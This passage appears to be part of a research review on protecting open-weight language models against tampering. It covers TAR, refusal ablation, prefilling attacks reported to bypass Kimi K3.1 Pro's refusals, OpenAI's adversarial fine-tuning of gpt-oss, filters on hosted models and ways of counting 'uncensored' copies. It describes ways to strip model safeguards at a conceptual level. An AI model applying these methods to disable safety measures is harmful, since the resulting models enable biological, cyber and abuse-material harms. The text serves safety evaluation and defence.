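Developers would prefer a defence that works on a finished model, because filtering means training again from scratch. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR for this purpose. Its main version starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning. At each step, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original so that the attack would work less well:

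loss = λ₁·(hazard remaining after the simulated attack) + λ₂·(damage to ordinary abilities)

When Tamirisa and colleagues used the first term to reward wrong predictions after the attack, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but the attack then recovered. The model eventually learned to hold the attack back throughout when they instead rewarded uncertainty, meaning probabilities spread evenly over the possible next tokens.

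TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, mostly of 500 steps. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions, where guessing scores 25%, and accuracy on general knowledge before any attack. RMU is a standard unlearning method.

| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
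| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. The scores after the attacks are also averages, not worst cases. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was weaker against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training. A separate version for refusal was much less effective, lowering the attack success rate after fine-tuning from 72.5% to 63.9%.

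Qi and colleagues re-examined the released biology model a few months later, when TAR's designers were claiming resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They found that changing only the random seed of the fine-tuning could make the defence fail, as could small changes to the learning-rate schedule or the format of the test questions. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which TAR was designed to resist, so their tests fell within its threat model.

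Later evaluations, including Che and colleagues', also found more damage to the model. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and fragile and made the model less fluent. Casper and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which designers often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but the best defences added after pretraining last only several hundred steps when other teams run the attacks.

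TAR's designers did not test it against edits such as ablation. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper on attacks that need no training, argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete standard, because users can change a model's activations with much less computation. TAR gave uneven protection against ablation, which its training had not simulated. When Kuo and colleagues ablated a version of TAR trained for refusal, the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 26%, compared with 85% for the ablated model without TAR. On another set, it reached 62% with TAR.

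### Safeguards outside the weights

The provider of a hosted model can verify customers' identities, screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and repair or withdraw the model. These measures don't rely on the model's weights, so they can stop a harmful answer even when the model no longer refuses. For example, if an ablated model complied with 95% of harmful requests and a filter caught 99% of the resulting answers, fewer than 1% of the requests would lead to a harmful answer reaching the user.

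That figure assumes ordinary requests, and Rathi and Radford note that people with few resources have found wordings that get past such filters. Filtered training data can limit the damage when this happens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information in its prompt would then be an advantage, although it is a weakness in a downloaded model.

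None of these controls works on a downloaded model, but a developer can keep some control by publishing only some of the model's layers and running the rest on its own servers. Casper and colleagues treat this as a possible stage before full release. However, attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden portion if it is small, and communicating with the server slows the model down.

### What an ablation test shows about each safeguard

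Refusal ablation is informative only about safeguards that work through refusal. The table lists what it can show about each type of safeguard and which test is more useful for those that don't work through refusal.

| Safeguard | What ablation can show | More useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Whether an edit removes it | Ablation, followed by stronger attacks |
| Unlearning, including TAR's main version | Very little, because the model gives wrong answers instead of refusing | Brief fine-tuning on harmless text from the same field |
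| Filtered training data | Whether refusals were hiding knowledge that the filter missed | Long fine-tuning on the removed subject, and questions with source documents supplied |
| Filters, monitoring and account checks | Nothing | Attacks on the whole hosted system |

A tester who measures only compliance can badly misjudge a filtered model. If the developer also trained the model to refuse, ablation may raise its compliance from 2% to 98% and make the safeguards look worthless, even though its answers about the removed subject are no better than guesses. The safety gap avoids this mistake because it also measures accuracy.

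Low accuracy after ablation doesn't prove that filtering worked, because the model may be too small to have learned the subject from any data, or the edit may have damaged it. The best comparison is with a model trained in the same way on unfiltered data, but outsiders rarely have one. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models.

Ablation can again reveal something about a filtered model once someone supplies the missing knowledge. If the model can read a hazardous paper and explain it, it has the capability while the paper is in the prompt, and a trained refusal may be all that stops it from helping. Testers should therefore ablate a filtered model and question it both with and without the relevant documents.

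## What developers, auditors and governments do in practice

Developers of open-weight models seldom report how well their safeguards work after someone edits or retrains the model. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards (documents that describe a model on release) for ten families of language models from 2025. They chose the most downloaded recent model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of October 2025. The table shows how many of the ten developers mention each kind of safeguard.

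| Safeguard | Developers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

The passages on training data range from a few sentences about Alibaba's Qwen3 to a full section about IBM's Granite-3.3. Some describe later safety training instead of filtering the pretraining data. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, the durable protection came from pretraining filters.

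The table counts disclosures, so a zero doesn't prove that nobody used the measure. Casper and colleagues can't tell whether developers skip these measures, use them without documenting them, or lack methods that work. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia also published separate filter models, which the table leaves out because users can disable them.

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues looked more closely at three developers. Meta said it had assessed the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks of its Llama models, but published neither the methods nor the results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its reasoning model R1. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 gave low compliance rates for requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As far as the researchers could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tried to remove the safeguards before testing. Unedited Qwen-2.5 models often complied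 when the researchers asked about weapons and cyberattacks, so Alibaba's choice of topics may have hidden a weakness that exists even without tampering.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Of the developers in the table, only OpenAI reported a tampering test, which it ran on the larger of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

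Other developers had estimated misuse by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that attackers don't have to use the released version. An attacker might train the model to stop refusing, or even to be better at dangerous work. Training for ordinary biology or security work can also teach the model the same dangerous skills by accident.

Testing only for lost refusals would have missed any such gain in skill. It would have found no lost refusals in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, because the original gpt-oss never refused in them. OpenAI therefore tried to measure the model's maximum capability.

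Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has machine learning expertise and good training software, can collect specialised data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate such an attacker, OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement learning methods. It tested two of the three risk areas it tracks, biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because it judged gpt-oss too far from a dangerous level for extra training to matter.

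OpenAI first trained a version of its model that almost never refused and still scored as well as before on general science questions. For biology, it then trained the model on specialised material while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw to find a hidden string, and reserved the professional-level challenges for testing.

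OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own hosted model o3. It used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests and the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time, for the cybersecurity tests. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
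|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional security challenges | Lower | Not compared |

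In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the score by less than the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models on five emulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Every model failed on all five unless it received hints. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

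### From the test to the release

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On nearly every test, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored no higher than o3. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might add slightly to publicly available biological capabilities but would not advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model, though OpenAI also weighs threat models and the available safeguards.

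Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and from the browsing tool. A tester with far less money might therefore have found much of that improvement by removing the refusals, perhaps with ablation, and connecting the model to a search engine.

When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, they did not fine-tune the others or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. This makes the case for releasing gpt-oss stronger than it appears from the scores. However, their training sets were fairly small, their agents used simple tools, and they did not retrain gpt-oss on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker who improved on these methods could end up with a more dangerous model.

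Filtering gpt-oss's biology training data seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, to stop refusing. The two then did about equally well on biology. The claim that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss rests on this result, but it is weak evidence against stricter filters, because a model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain.

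Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging each release against what is already available. If every new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

### Open-weight releases in late 2026

That warning is relevant to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model becoming steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had aimed for this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two of the later training stages. It removed that material before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

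Moonshot then measured the effect by asking models to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The table combines figures from Maier and from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
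| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. By this standard, the release was acceptable because other models were already stronger. The standard sets no upper limit, so the acceptable level of ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

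Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it is useful, but it doesn't test tampering. Moonshot made both versions itself, so the figures don't show how much work an attacker would need to recover the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the model probably retains whatever K3 had learned about security. A tester could measure the work needed by fine-tuning the released model on security material for different lengths of time and recording how soon it approaches 90.5%.

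Anyone can try this, because Moonshot AI has published the weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at Hugging Face. The model still solves 81% of such tasks, so whether it refuses matters a great deal. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but on up to 99.4% with prefilling.

The French company Mistral opened a preview of its Large 4 model on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights at the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, reports that the company set aside about three weeks for testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, because a developer can change the safeguards or the release plan until the weights are out.

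Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The public therefore received a different version from the one first previewed, and any early finding about its safeguards or hacking ability would need checking on the final weights. OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem because it tested a nearly finished gpt-oss with capabilities similar to the released model's.

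Companies can customise Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, with their own data, which Amazon (2026) presents as a main benefit of open weights. Ordinary customisation can weaken refusals by accident, as it did with Llama 8B in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues. A useful tampering test for Ergo would therefore include fine-tuning on harmless data as well as deliberate attacks.

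Amazon's own comparisons also show that open-weight models are more competitive with hosted ones than they were when gpt-oss was released. On the DeepSWE programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, ahead of two leading hosted models, Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2%). On Amazon's test of very long tasks, the hosted models were still far ahead, scoring 60.1% and 44.9% against 13.1% for K3.1 Pro and 20.5% for Ergo. OpenAI could defend the release of gpt-oss partly by showing that o3 was better at almost everything. A developer whose open-weight model already matches the best hosted ones can't use that defence and has to show that the model is safe enough in absolute terms.

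### Outside testers and official guidance

Outside testers can face obstacles even when they have a model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith. Some even impose legal terms or technical barriers that hinder safety testing.

Testing before release still requires the developer's cooperation. For gpt-oss, OpenAI worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, on the four outside biology tests. These covered the versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned for maximum capability, so outside specialists could help assess the model without its safeguards. OpenAI did not publish the fine-tuned weights. Comparisons with other models can also become outdated quickly. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished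 its analysis, so the four tests leave out two of the three open-weight competitors.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has been closely involved in this research. Four of Casper's coauthors on the review work there, and according to the review, the institute's 2025 overview of open-weight safeguards covers tampering tests. Under the institute's principles, developers should name the threat actors they are guarding against, and for a model with public weights, these have to include people who edit it. NIST's "model control" category also covers the ability to edit a model.

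This guidance helps a tester define the attack, but Casper and colleagues find that there is not yet a standard procedure for tampering tests. Software such as TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit makes the tests easier to run, though neither covers every kind of edit. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure the strength of an attack. Some count training steps, while others count tokens, computing time or human effort. These measures can give very different impressions, since thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes. A rule that required models to resist tampering would have to specify how strong an attack they must withstand and the unit used to measure it.

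### Counting modified models

Casper and colleagues report that "thousands" of models have had their safeguards disabled, a rough figure that is still the best available. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available, but don't give a number.

A more exact count can't rely on the models' names. A search for words such as "uncensored" misses edited models with ordinary names, as well as every model that someone edited privately or only while it was running. It also includes models whose edit failed, and may count one edited model several times if people have uploaded compressed copies.

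Researchers can instead compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little compute, but the number of pairs grows quickly. 2,000 models make about 2 million pairs, and Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models a day. Current methods also work poorly on models made by merging several others. They work even less well on models trained to imitate an older model's answers, because the two may have no weights in common.

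Developers could make tracing easier by building a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights before release. Existing watermarks may not survive fine-tuning, merging or compression, which are all routine for open-weight models. Hosting platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules, and testing every upload for missing safeguards would take a lot of computing power.

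Even an exact count of edited models would not show how many people use them or what they use them for. Evidence of harm is clearer for image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.
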